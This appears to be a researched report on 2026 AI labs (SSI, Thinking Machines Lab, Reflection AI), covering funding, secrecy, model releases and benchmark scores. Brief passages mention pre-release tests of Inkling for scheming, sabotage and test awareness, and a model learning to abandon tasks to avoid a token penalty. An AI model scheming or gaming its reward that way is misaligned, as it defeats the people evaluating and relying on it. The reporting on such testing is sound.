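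Governments can still restrict the use of a published model. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order barring DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement, as Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. They found it unclear how the order would apply to models other developers had retrained from DeepSeek's weights.

Samsung led a €3 billion round in September that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Mistral's Large 4 is among the stronger open-weight models but behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek still publishes weights, and its second outside round, in November, valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

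## Safe Superintelligence: billions raised and no public model

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director and later its chief scientist, left the company in May 2024. Six months earlier he had voted with other board members to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but within days he regretted it and called for Altman's return. On 19 June 2024 he announced a new lab, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). His co-founders were Daniel Levy, who had worked with him at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had been an AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*). SSI has since raised billions of dollars but has not shown the public a model.

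Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. On their website, the founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to improve their AI "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and to keep the work free of short-term commercial pressure. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, summarises this as a promise of no interim releases. That goes slightly further than the founders did. Having only one product rules out a series of commercial chatbots, but it allows research papers and demonstrations, though SSI has published neither.

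FutureSearch estimates that SSI has roughly 50 staff, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Anthropic was about that size when it trained the first Claude, so a small team alone would not prevent SSI from building a good model.

### The money, and a founder's departure

FutureSearch lists three funding rounds:

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Several venture firms |
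| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

These add up to $8 billion. The first $3 billion is fairly certain, because Sutskever gave the same total in November 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed the size of its investment, and the $5 billion figure comes from press reports, including one by Bloomberg that Verdict cites.

Other published totals differ. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives "more than $7 billion". FutureSearch also found company profiles with totals of $3 billion, $6 billion and $14.1 billion. The $3 billion figure is out of date. Counting Nvidia's money but missing one of the earlier rounds gives $6 billion or $7 billion, which may be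 how those totals arose. No combination of the rounds gives $14.1 billion, which FutureSearch calls fabricated.

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in the seven months between its first two funding rounds, while it had about 20 employees and no revenue. Investors were mainly paying for the team, as they were at other labs funded before they had a model. When an interviewer asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer "will reveal itself".

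Two of SSI's investors, Alphabet and Nvidia, also supply chips. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that both had bought shares. That same week, Alphabet's Google agreed to supply SSI with its AI chips, called TPUs. SSI relied mainly on TPUs until the July 2026 deal gave it access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within a year. Globes expects Nvidia to earn its investment back through chip sales, in which case Nvidia could benefit from the deal even if SSI's research fails.

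Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025, and Sutskever turned it down. Gross, then chief executive, left that summer to join Meta's new superintelligence lab. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. Gross was better known as an investor and manager than as a researcher, so his departure probably hurt SSI's research less than losing Sutskever would have.

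### Judging a lab that publishes nothing

Investors can ask to see private results. Nvidia and SSI wrote in their joint announcement of July 2026 that Nvidia had invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research" (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia's engineers understand AI training, and Nvidia reportedly invested $5 billion, so it is reasonable to conclude that SSI had something that impressed well-informed people.

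The announcement doesn't support much more than that, because the companies gave no test results and did not say what Nvidia saw or who chose it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Sutskever's past breakthroughs and looked forward to new ones. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia had credited SSI with "a number of significant research milestones", but the announcement mentions none. Selection is also a problem, because an investor who saw the research and was unimpressed would have had no reason to announce it.

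Even good private results might not hold up in a larger model. Sutskever said in July that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", which suggests that the research had worked on a smaller scale. He had defended small experiments in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made his name in 2012, was trained on two chips. The first experiments with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. AlexNet and the transformer are known successes, but an investor has to pick such experiments in advance from many that look just as promising.

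Everyone else has to rely on the founders' records, interviews and leaks. Sutskever's record is among the best in the field. He worked on AlexNet and the GPT models, and led research that resulted in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. This is a good reason to think he can recognise an important idea and attract people to work on it. But he did that work with different colleagues, and it cannot show whether SSI's current idea is right.

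Sutskever has described some of SSI's aims in interviews. He told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared the AI he wants to a gifted 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. Such a system would need continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after its initial training. When Patel asked how to build it, Sutskever said he had opinions but could not discuss them freely. The Decoder quotes a later hint that SSI is studying "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". These remarks are good evidence of what SSI is trying to do, but not of whether any of it works.

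Leaks can reveal things that a company won't, but they are easy to misread.

### The rumour of August 2026

Gavin Baker runs Atreides Management, which has invested in SSI. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he said on the podcast Invest Like the Best in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. FutureSearch dates the remark to July. The notes for what appears to be the episode list a passage on continual learning but do not mention SSI, so Baker may have made the remark only in passing. On 7 August, Chen's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* (2026) repeated the claim, attributing it to "an influential investor".

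Baker was in a position to know the plan, but he also stood to gain if other investors became more excited about SSI. Even if he described the plan correctly, SSI could have changed it later.

On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model or the company. Later that day Andrew Curran, who follows AI news, wrote that a lab outside the top few had made a breakthrough in continual learning. He said he was passing on unverified rumours and knew little about the model.

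机器之心 connected these posts to SSI because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in SSI, Sutskever had talked about continual learning, and Baker had said the model would arrive in August. The connection was plausible but weak, since Andreessen Horowitz has also backed other labs, including Mistral and xAI, and many other labs are interested in continual learning. 机器之心 acknowledged that the breakthrough was unconfirmed and that Casado had given no test results.

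The next day, Globes reported that Baker had said SSI would launch the model "by early next week". The following Monday was 31 August, so this was probably the same August deadline reworded. Unnamed experts told Globes that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model, and that it could update its own weights while reading a document. Globes also quoted a University of Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an unnamed company and found that it knew everything the researcher had written in 15 years. Continual learning could explain this, but a conventional model could do much the same if it had trained on the researcher's publications or could search for them.

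By then people were discussing the model's design and its effect on demand for chips, but only Baker had both named SSI and given a date, and SSI had confirmed nothing. A week earlier, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) had described how such stories grow. A leaker posts a claim on X, a larger account repeats it, and investors and executives add their own guesses. Readers may then mistake a dozen posts for a dozen independent sources.

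SSI launched nothing in August. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) found that SSI had still released nothing by 26 November, despite further rumours in October. No launch had made the news by early December either. In August, FutureSearch had estimated a 38% chance that SSI would show anything publicly in 2026, but it later cut that estimate to 3%. Casado may well have tried an excellent model, but there is no good evidence that it came from SSI.

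### Should a lab release nothing until the end?

SSI calls its plan a "straight shot" because it will work directly on superintelligence instead of selling weaker models along the way. Sutskever mainly argues that competing in the market forces a lab into difficult trade-offs. For example, a lab with customers may release a model early because a rival has just launched one. Anthropic kept its first Claude internal in 2022 partly to avoid starting such a race, and SSI has kept everything it builds internal.

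A lab without a product can also concentrate its people and chips on research. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was estimated to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised by then. Sutskever replied that larger labs divide their research compute among many projects and spend much of their money on serving customers and building product features. That narrows the gap in research spending, but SSI evidently still wanted far more compute, since it agreed eight months later to expand tenfold.

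Secrecy also helps, because if SSI has an idea that works on a few chips, a larger rival could copy it and scale it up first.

The main argument against the plan is that developers find many faults only when other people use a system. Patel compared AI to aircraft and the Linux operating system, which became safer and more reliable as people noticed failures and engineers fixed them. He doubted that anyone could make superintelligence safe mostly by thinking about it beforehand. Testers inside a lab may share its assumptions, and fifty people cannot try everything that millions of users would.

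Continual learning strengthens this objection. A model that learns on the job keeps changing after release, so pre-release tests apply only to its starting point. 机器之心 notes that learning a new task can erase older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and might also change a model's safety limits unpredictably. If SSI is building such a system, it has more reason than most labs to start with a small release and monitor it closely.

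The public also has less time to prepare. People who have used a series of improving models have some idea of what the next one might do, and governments can write rules based on actual problems. If a lab releases nothing until its final system is ready, both have to adjust all at once to something more powerful than they have ever used.

The plan also leaves SSI accountable mainly to its investors. The founders promised that safety would stay ahead of capability, but they have published nothing that would let anyone check. The lab still faces some financial pressure despite having no customers, since Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. SSI could answer part of this objection without releasing a model by letting independent evaluators test its systems in private and publish what they find, but it has not announced any such arrangement.

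Secrecy would also complicate cooperation between labs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase. Other labs could not easily tell whether SSI was keeping to such an agreement.

Sutskever has accepted some of these criticisms. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because there was value in people seeing powerful AI for themselves. He argued that an essay about AI cannot have the same effect as watching an AI do something. He also said SSI would release the final system gradually even if it took the straight shot.

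Sutskever also said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". Releasing weaker systems first would give the public earlier experience with AI, which gradually rolling out a finished superintelligence would not, but it would also mean giving up much of SSI's original plan. Sutskever said only that his change of mind might affect the company's plans.

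The podcast listing for Patel (2025), *Ilya Sutskever*, dates the interview to 25 November 2025, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary written the same day, confirms this. FutureSearch's forecast on the form of SSI's first release also gives November 2025, but its article on when SSI will release a model wrongly gives July 2026, which makes the remarks look like a sign of an approaching launch. Sutskever was speaking eight months before the Nvidia deal and nine months before the rumour. In the July 2026 announcement, SSI still described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with one product.

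## Thinking Machines Lab: a restricted tool before a first model

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025. Like SSI, the San Francisco company raised billions of dollars before it had a model. But within eight months it released its first product, Tinker, a tool for retraining other developers' models. In May 2026 it previewed a voice system, and in July it published the weights of Inkling, its first general model. By then three of its six cofounders had left for Meta or OpenAI.

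### Founders, money and votes

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024. Barret Zoph, who had led post-training there, resigned the same day and became the new company's chief technology officer. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's first researchers, became chief scientist after about six months at Anthropic. The other cofounders were Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI, Luke Metz, who had worked on ChatGPT, and Andrew Tulloch, who had spent more than a decade at Meta before joining OpenAI. The team had about 30 people at launch, roughly two thirds of them from OpenAI.

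Several cofounders had specialised in post-training, the work of turning a pretrained model into a useful one. That helps explain why the company's first product was for post-training.

In July 2025 Andreessen Horowitz led a $2 billion investment that valued the company at $12 billion. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, this was a record for a seed round. If the $12 billion included the new money, investors bought a sixth of the company and valued the team and its plans at $10 billion.

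Investors got little say in return for their money. Press reports in 2025 said that Murati's vote on the board counts as the number of directors plus one, so on a board of five she would have six votes and the other four directors one each. Founding staff reportedly hold shares with 100 times the normal votes and let Murati vote on their behalf. She had seen a board remove a chief executive in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and gave her the job on an interim basis for a few days.

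In June 2026, at her first public appearance in 18 months, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). If the reports about her votes are right, her own company's board cannot provide such a check.

### Three cofounders leave

Tulloch left first, joining Meta in October 2025 while it was spending heavily to hire from rival labs. The Wall Street Journal had reported in August that he turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta disputed. Because he left within a year, he may have given up a valuable stake in Thinking Machines, depending on its vesting terms, which are not public.

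On 14 January 2026 Murati posted that the company had parted ways with Zoph. His replacement was Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, a programming library that most AI researchers use. About an hour later, Fidji Simo, head of OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and a third researcher, Sam Schoenholz, were returning to OpenAI.

The two companies gave different accounts. Wired reported that Thinking Machines had fired Zoph over concerns about his conduct, and that a source accused him of sharing confidential information with competitors. Wired could not verify that accusation. Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company had been working on the hires for weeks, that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns about him.

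Both accounts of the timing could be true, since Murati may have dismissed someone who was already leaving. The public evidence does not show whether her concerns were justified, and each company had an interest in its own version. Half of the cofounders left within a year of the launch. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* that more staff have since joined Meta and OpenAI.

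The effect on fundraising is harder to measure. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the company was discussing a new round at a valuation of about $50 billion. In July 2026, Ghaffary still wrote only that the company was said to have discussed a larger round. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* gives a lower valuation, at least $40 billion before the investment, for a round of at least $1 billion that the existing investor Accel might lead.

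The departures probably made investors more cautious, but the company also had no general model to show them until July. Even the lower price would be more than three times the valuation of the seed round. Nvidia, already a shareholder, invested again in March 2026 as part of a long-term agreement to supply the company with chips. Axios mentions a reported multibillion-dollar deal with Google's cloud business. Suppliers and investors evidently did not think the company depended entirely on the three who had left.

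### Tinker: retraining other labs' models

Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning, on 1 October 2025. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Developers can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, but a large one needs many chips working together, and keeping them running takes considerable work.

Tinker splits this job between the customer and Thinking Machines. On an ordinary computer, the customer writes a short program that picks a model, supplies the examples and sets how the answers are scored. Thinking Machines runs the training on its own chips and, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, handles scheduling and recovery when a chip crashes. The first models on offer came from Meta and Alibaba, and The Decoder reported that customers could switch between them by changing one line of code.

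The service is affordable because it does not change the original model. It uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each table of weights W and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Each customer therefore needs only a small file of their own, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), several teams can share one copy of the large model. But such a small addition can hold only a limited amount of new information, so LoRA is better suited to teaching a model a task than a large new body of knowledge.

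Tinker began as a free private beta with a waitlist. Early users included a Princeton group that trained models to prove theorems, chemists at Stanford, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of untrustworthy AI systems. Wired reported that Thinking Machines Lab vetted applicants to prevent misuse and planned to add automated checks. The company does not seem to have published its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whom it turned away.

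This vetting differed from OpenAI's screening of GPT-3 applicants because anyone could already download the models that Tinker offered and retrain them elsewhere. Vetting could therefore stop only people who lacked the hardware or skill to do so. It still had some value, since Tinker was designed to remove those obstacles.

Thinking Machines ended the waitlist in December 2025 and began charging for the service. Tinker was the company's source of revenue when Inkling came out, according to Ghaffary, and its customers included the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, which used it to improve AI on financial tasks.

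### Interaction models and the company's own scores

The company's first models of its own were for conversation. With most AI systems, the user finishes speaking or typing and then waits for an answer. On 11 May 2026 the company announced what it called interaction models, designed to avoid that wait, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model* (2026).

The research model, TML-Interaction-Small, divides time into slices of 200 milliseconds. In each slice it takes in sound and video and produces output, so it can listen and speak at once. It could translate someone who is still talking, or interrupt when it sees something on camera. A second, slower model works in the background on questions that need reasoning or outside tools, while the first keeps the conversation going.

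In the company's own published tests, the model responded in about 0.40 seconds, or two of its slices. It scored much higher than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 on tests that depend on timing, such as counting repeated actions, but lower on tests of general intelligence when OpenAI's system used its strongest reasoning setting.

These results are plausible, because a model that waits its turn will do poorly on a test of when to speak. They are less useful for judging whether people would prefer the new system, because a model that interrupts at the wrong moments could be more annoying than one that waits.

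Particle.news' *Thinking Machines Introduces Interaction Models for Real-Time, Multimodal AI* noted in May that nobody had verified the claims. Thinking Machines promised a closed research preview in the following months and a wider release later in 2026. No independent test results seem to have appeared since. Outsiders with access could easily check the response time and many of the timing tests.

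Semafor questioned the system's commercial prospects, noting that the largest labs are also working on voice and could release something similar. A restricted preview gives a small lab time to improve its system, but announcing it months before customers can use it also gives competitors time to respond.

### Inkling, released for download

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). It accepts text, images and audio, and answers in text. Anyone may download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Mistral and xAI also chose for their first open models. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 975 gigabytes and need the memory of at least thirteen H100 chips, so most customers will use Inkling through Tinker or a hosting company.

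The company trained the model on 45 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than three times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, but only about a ninth of the threshold in California's law. At 25% utilisation, the run would take about 12.4 million H100 hours, or $25 million at $2 an hour. This is a rough estimate, because the company used newer chips and the formula treats every kind of token alike. It still suggests that Inkling's final pretraining run cost little more than 1% of the seed round.

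The company says it trained Inkling from scratch rather than starting from another developer's weights. But according to Axios, it used data generated by other open models in the last phase of training, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Some of Inkling's behaviour therefore comes from other labs' work.

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, found several unusual details in the published design, including its method for tracking the order of tokens. Determining whether these choices made the model better would require training similar models with and without them.

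The safety documents were thin at first. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and found almost nothing of interest in the document about training data. In the copy of the card published as Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-NVFP4*, every model compared scored between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests. These scores hardly distinguish the models, and refusals matter less when users can train a model to stop refusing.

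Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) filled in much of the gap on 31 July, sixteen days after the release. Before launch, four organisations had received early access:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including children |
| FAR.AI | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
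| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and awareness of being under test |

The company also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. For an open-weight release, this test is more useful than checking refusals because it resembles what a determined attacker would do. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

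This is plausible, because stronger open models were already available. But, as with GPT-2's four sizes, each release raises the baseline for the next, so many small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Thinking Machines seems aware of the problem, since it proposes staged releases for more powerful models, beginning with monitored API access or fine-tuning on the developer's own computers. It previewed Inkling-Small, a version with 276 billion parameters, on 15 July but held back the weights until it had finished testing about two weeks later.

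### How Inkling scored

Inkling scored 41 at launch on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model*, 2026). That was three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous leader among American open models, and well above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 24.

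Artificial Analysis also tested how often Inkling makes things up. The model answered 40% of a set of factual questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 63%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 63% of the questions it failed to get right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 38% of all the questions and declined the other 22%. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives a score of 2, which is low for a leading open model but better than other American ones.

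In October Artificial Analysis replaced much of the index with harder tests. The table compares the models on version 5 of the index. Scores for the two Inkling models come from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*, and scores for other developers' models come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
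| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open since November | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | Open | 31 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Open | 13 |

The Inkling scores come from a slightly later revision, 5.0.2. Inkling scored 12 on the previous revision, so these small updates do not explain the gap. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling* gives a median of 23 for open models of similar size.

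Inkling's score fell from 41 in July to 13 in the autumn because the new tests are harder, not because the model got worse. Several of the models in the table are also newer than Inkling. GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer comparison because it was already available when Inkling launched. It scored 61 in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If the index had not changed much since July, Inkling started about 20 points behind OpenAI's best model.

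The leading closed models have improved since version 5 came out. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than its predecessor. Thinking Machines, which released its first general model only in July, has also improved quickly. Inkling 2 Small scores 18 points higher than the first Inkling and roughly matches DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

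Inkling's price does not make up for its low score. It uses fewer tokens than many rivals, but on version 5 it costs $1.35 per task at its highest setting. Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $1.27 per task with a score of 55. Customers who don't need to customize a model or run it privately have little reason to choose Inkling.

### The claim about customisation

Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and independent scores support that assessment. The lab recommended Inkling as a good base for customisation, citing its mix of inputs, efficient reasoning and availability on Tinker.

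Artificial Analysis runs each model as the developer released it, with no further training on the task, so its overall index does not test whether a model is a good base for such training. A model could score poorly on the index and still learn a bank's paperwork quickly from a few thousand examples. The index also has no speech test among its nine, so Inkling's ability to understand audio does not count toward its score.

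The score is still relevant because fine-tuning builds on a model's existing abilities. If two models gain equally from fine-tuning, the stronger one will usually still be better afterward. Inkling scored more than 30 points below the best open model, so it would have to gain much more, or cost much less to adapt, to be the better choice for difficult work. For a narrow task, such as sorting recorded phone calls, the gap might hardly matter.

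In its own demonstration, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e", which instructions alone cannot reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the training data and the program, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. This shows that Inkling can operate Tinker and that Tinker can change Inkling's behaviour. But the company did not show another model attempting the same task, so the demonstration gives no reason to choose Inkling over a rival. Bridgewater's use of Tinker gives no reason either, since it began before Inkling's release.

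A proper test would fine-tune several open models on the same examples with the same budget, then compare how much each improved and its final score on new tasks of the same kind. Testers would need to repeat this for several kinds of work, including audio, because the best base model for legal documents may not be the best for customer calls. Outsiders can do this without the company's permission, since the weights are public and Tinker also offers other developers' models.

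Inkling's availability on Tinker is a different kind of advantage, because Thinking Machines decides which models the service supports. Being on Tinker may make the model convenient to customise, but another company could offer the same convenience for a stronger open model.

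## Reflection AI: eleven days between early access and open weights

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind early in 2024 and founded Reflection AI. The company has no connection with Reflection 70B, a disputed model from the same year. Like Thinking Machines Lab, it published the weights of its first general model in 2026. Selected users got access to the model, Beam, on 5 October, and anyone could download it eleven days later. By then the company had raised about $4.6 billion, more than twice Thinking Machines' seed round.

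### From coding agents to an American open model

Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as one of its founding engineers and worked on AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. According to Turing Post (2026), he later led post-training for Google's Gemini models, and Laskin led work on the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

They worked out of public view for a year and launched in March 2025 with $130 million, at a reported valuation of about $545 million. They planned to build an autonomous coding system first, then extend it to other computer work. Coding suits reinforcement learning because software can automatically check whether a program works. Their first product, Asimov, came out that July and answered engineers' questions about large codebases. When Turing Post tried to join its waitlist in March 2026, the sign-up link led to an old blog post.

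In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation and changed direction. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* announced that the company would build open models and promised to assess their capabilities and risks before releasing them. Antonoglou told Turing Post that reinforcement learning needs a powerful base model to start from, and that no Western developer was publishing one. He thought Meta's Llama 4 was not particularly strong.

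Reflection needed a good base model, but it could have started from the open weights of DeepSeek or Alibaba instead of making its own. The stronger reason to make one was commercial. Reflection hoped to sell to governments and large companies that want to control their own AI, and some of them will not use a Chinese model. Switching to pretraining was also expensive. A company that sells coding agents can earn money while it improves them, but a lab that pretrains its own model has to pay for that first.

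Reflection had about 60 staff when it changed direction, some of whom had worked on Gemini, AlphaCode or ChatGPT. By July 2026 it had around 230, according to FutureSearch. In the spring of 2026 it raised another $2.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, which gave the new investors 9.1% of the company. Sacra dates the round to March, and Turing Post to April. Reflection's valuation had more than tripled in about half a year, during which it released no model.

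Beam came out later than Reflection first planned, but within the year it had publicly promised. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* reported in October 2025 that the model would come in 2026. FutureSearch found that Reflection had originally aimed for early 2026, but from February said only that the model would come later in the year. In August the forecasters thought late January 2027 most likely, so Beam arrived earlier than they expected. It was well short of "the most powerful open-weight model in the world", which Antonoglou said he hoped to release in Heath's *Inside Reflection* (2026).

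### $150 million a month

Since July 2026 Reflection has rented Nvidia's GB300 chips at Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre, for about $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year. If it still had all the money it has ever raised and spent it on nothing else, it could pay the rent for a little over 30 months:

$4.6 billion ÷ $150 million a month ≈ 30.7 months

The real figure is lower, because Reflection has already spent some of the money and has staff to pay. It also has a computing contract worth more than $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, called this its second big purchase of capacity in a month. Setting aside $1 billion for Nebius leaves enough for about 24 months at Colossus 2. The SpaceX lease runs through 2029 and could cost up to $6.3 billion, $1.7 billion more than Reflection has raised.

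After the first three months, either Reflection or SpaceX can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so Reflection's firm commitment at any time is about $450 million. SpaceX might want the chips back for its own Grok models or find a customer who pays more. Ninety days would be long enough to finish a training run like Beam's, but Reflection could not count on the same chips for a year of experiments.

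Sales will not cover these bills soon. Reflection's own hosted version of Beam is free during its public beta, and the company has not set a price. FutureSearch's middle forecast is annualized revenue of $35 million by the end of 2027, which would pay for about one week a year at Colossus 2. The top of its range, $350 million, would pay for ten weeks. Reflection has agreements with the US Department of Energy, the Pentagon and the South Korean retailer Shinsegae, but FutureSearch found no price for any of them. The company will therefore probably need to raise more money within two years, cut its computing sharply or sell itself.

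Nvidia might provide the money. It has already invested $800 million in Reflection and makes the chips that the company rents. On 10 October, five days after the preview of Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more or buy Reflection, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026).

A third option was an acquihire, in which Nvidia would hire the staff and license the technology. This could avoid a long review, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*. TMTPost's *英伟达据悉洽谈追加投资或收购AI初创公司Reflection AI* says that a deal could come within weeks, or the talks could collapse. By 25 November FutureSearch had found no report of an outcome. Any of these deals would leave Beam's weights in circulation, but a new owner might not publish the next model.

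### Preview, weights and report

Reflection described Beam in a blog post on 5 October and said it would release the weights later that month. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a select group of users could try an early version through a waitlist. Reflection does not seem to have said who they were or how it chose them. It was still finishing its evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find failures.

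On 16 October Reflection published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and opened the free hosted version. It released the weights at full precision and in two compressed versions. The smaller one uses about half a byte per parameter, or roughly 250 gigabytes, and Reflection ran it on four of Nvidia's B300 chips. The company also shared its post-training methods, according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. But Turing Post notes that Reflection did not release the complete pretraining data or training pipeline, so outsiders can adapt Beam but cannot rebuild it.

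The full technical report followed on 19 November. That month Reflection also opened Laser, an autonomous tool for testing computer security, only to approved commercial partners.

### How Reflection trained Beam

Beam works only with text. It is a mixture of experts with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion training tokens. Only 13.7 trillion were distinct, so the model went through some of the text more than once. Code and scientific or technical writing made up 59% of the total. The usual rule of thumb gives:

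6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is almost exactly the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which came out nearly two years earlier, and less than a third of the estimate for Inkling. Reflection finished pretraining in under four weeks on 6,144 GB300 chips.

Reflection then used 10,500 chips for another four weeks of reinforcement learning, the founders' speciality, generating more than 100 million attempts at tasks. This took about 7.1 million chip-hours, compared with at most 4.1 million for pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took only about 0.2% of the chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, Beam's two runs would cost about $45 million, less than a third of one month's rent at Colossus 2. Most of Reflection's computing budget must therefore go on experiments and later models, and the company says it is already training a larger model.

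During reinforcement learning, Reflection rewarded Beam for solving a task and penalised it for exceeding a set token budget. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Antonoglou told Marshall (2026) that if a team applies the penalty carelessly, the model learns to give up on the task, because that takes the fewest tokens. He said that with enough training, a model learns to be both correct and brief.

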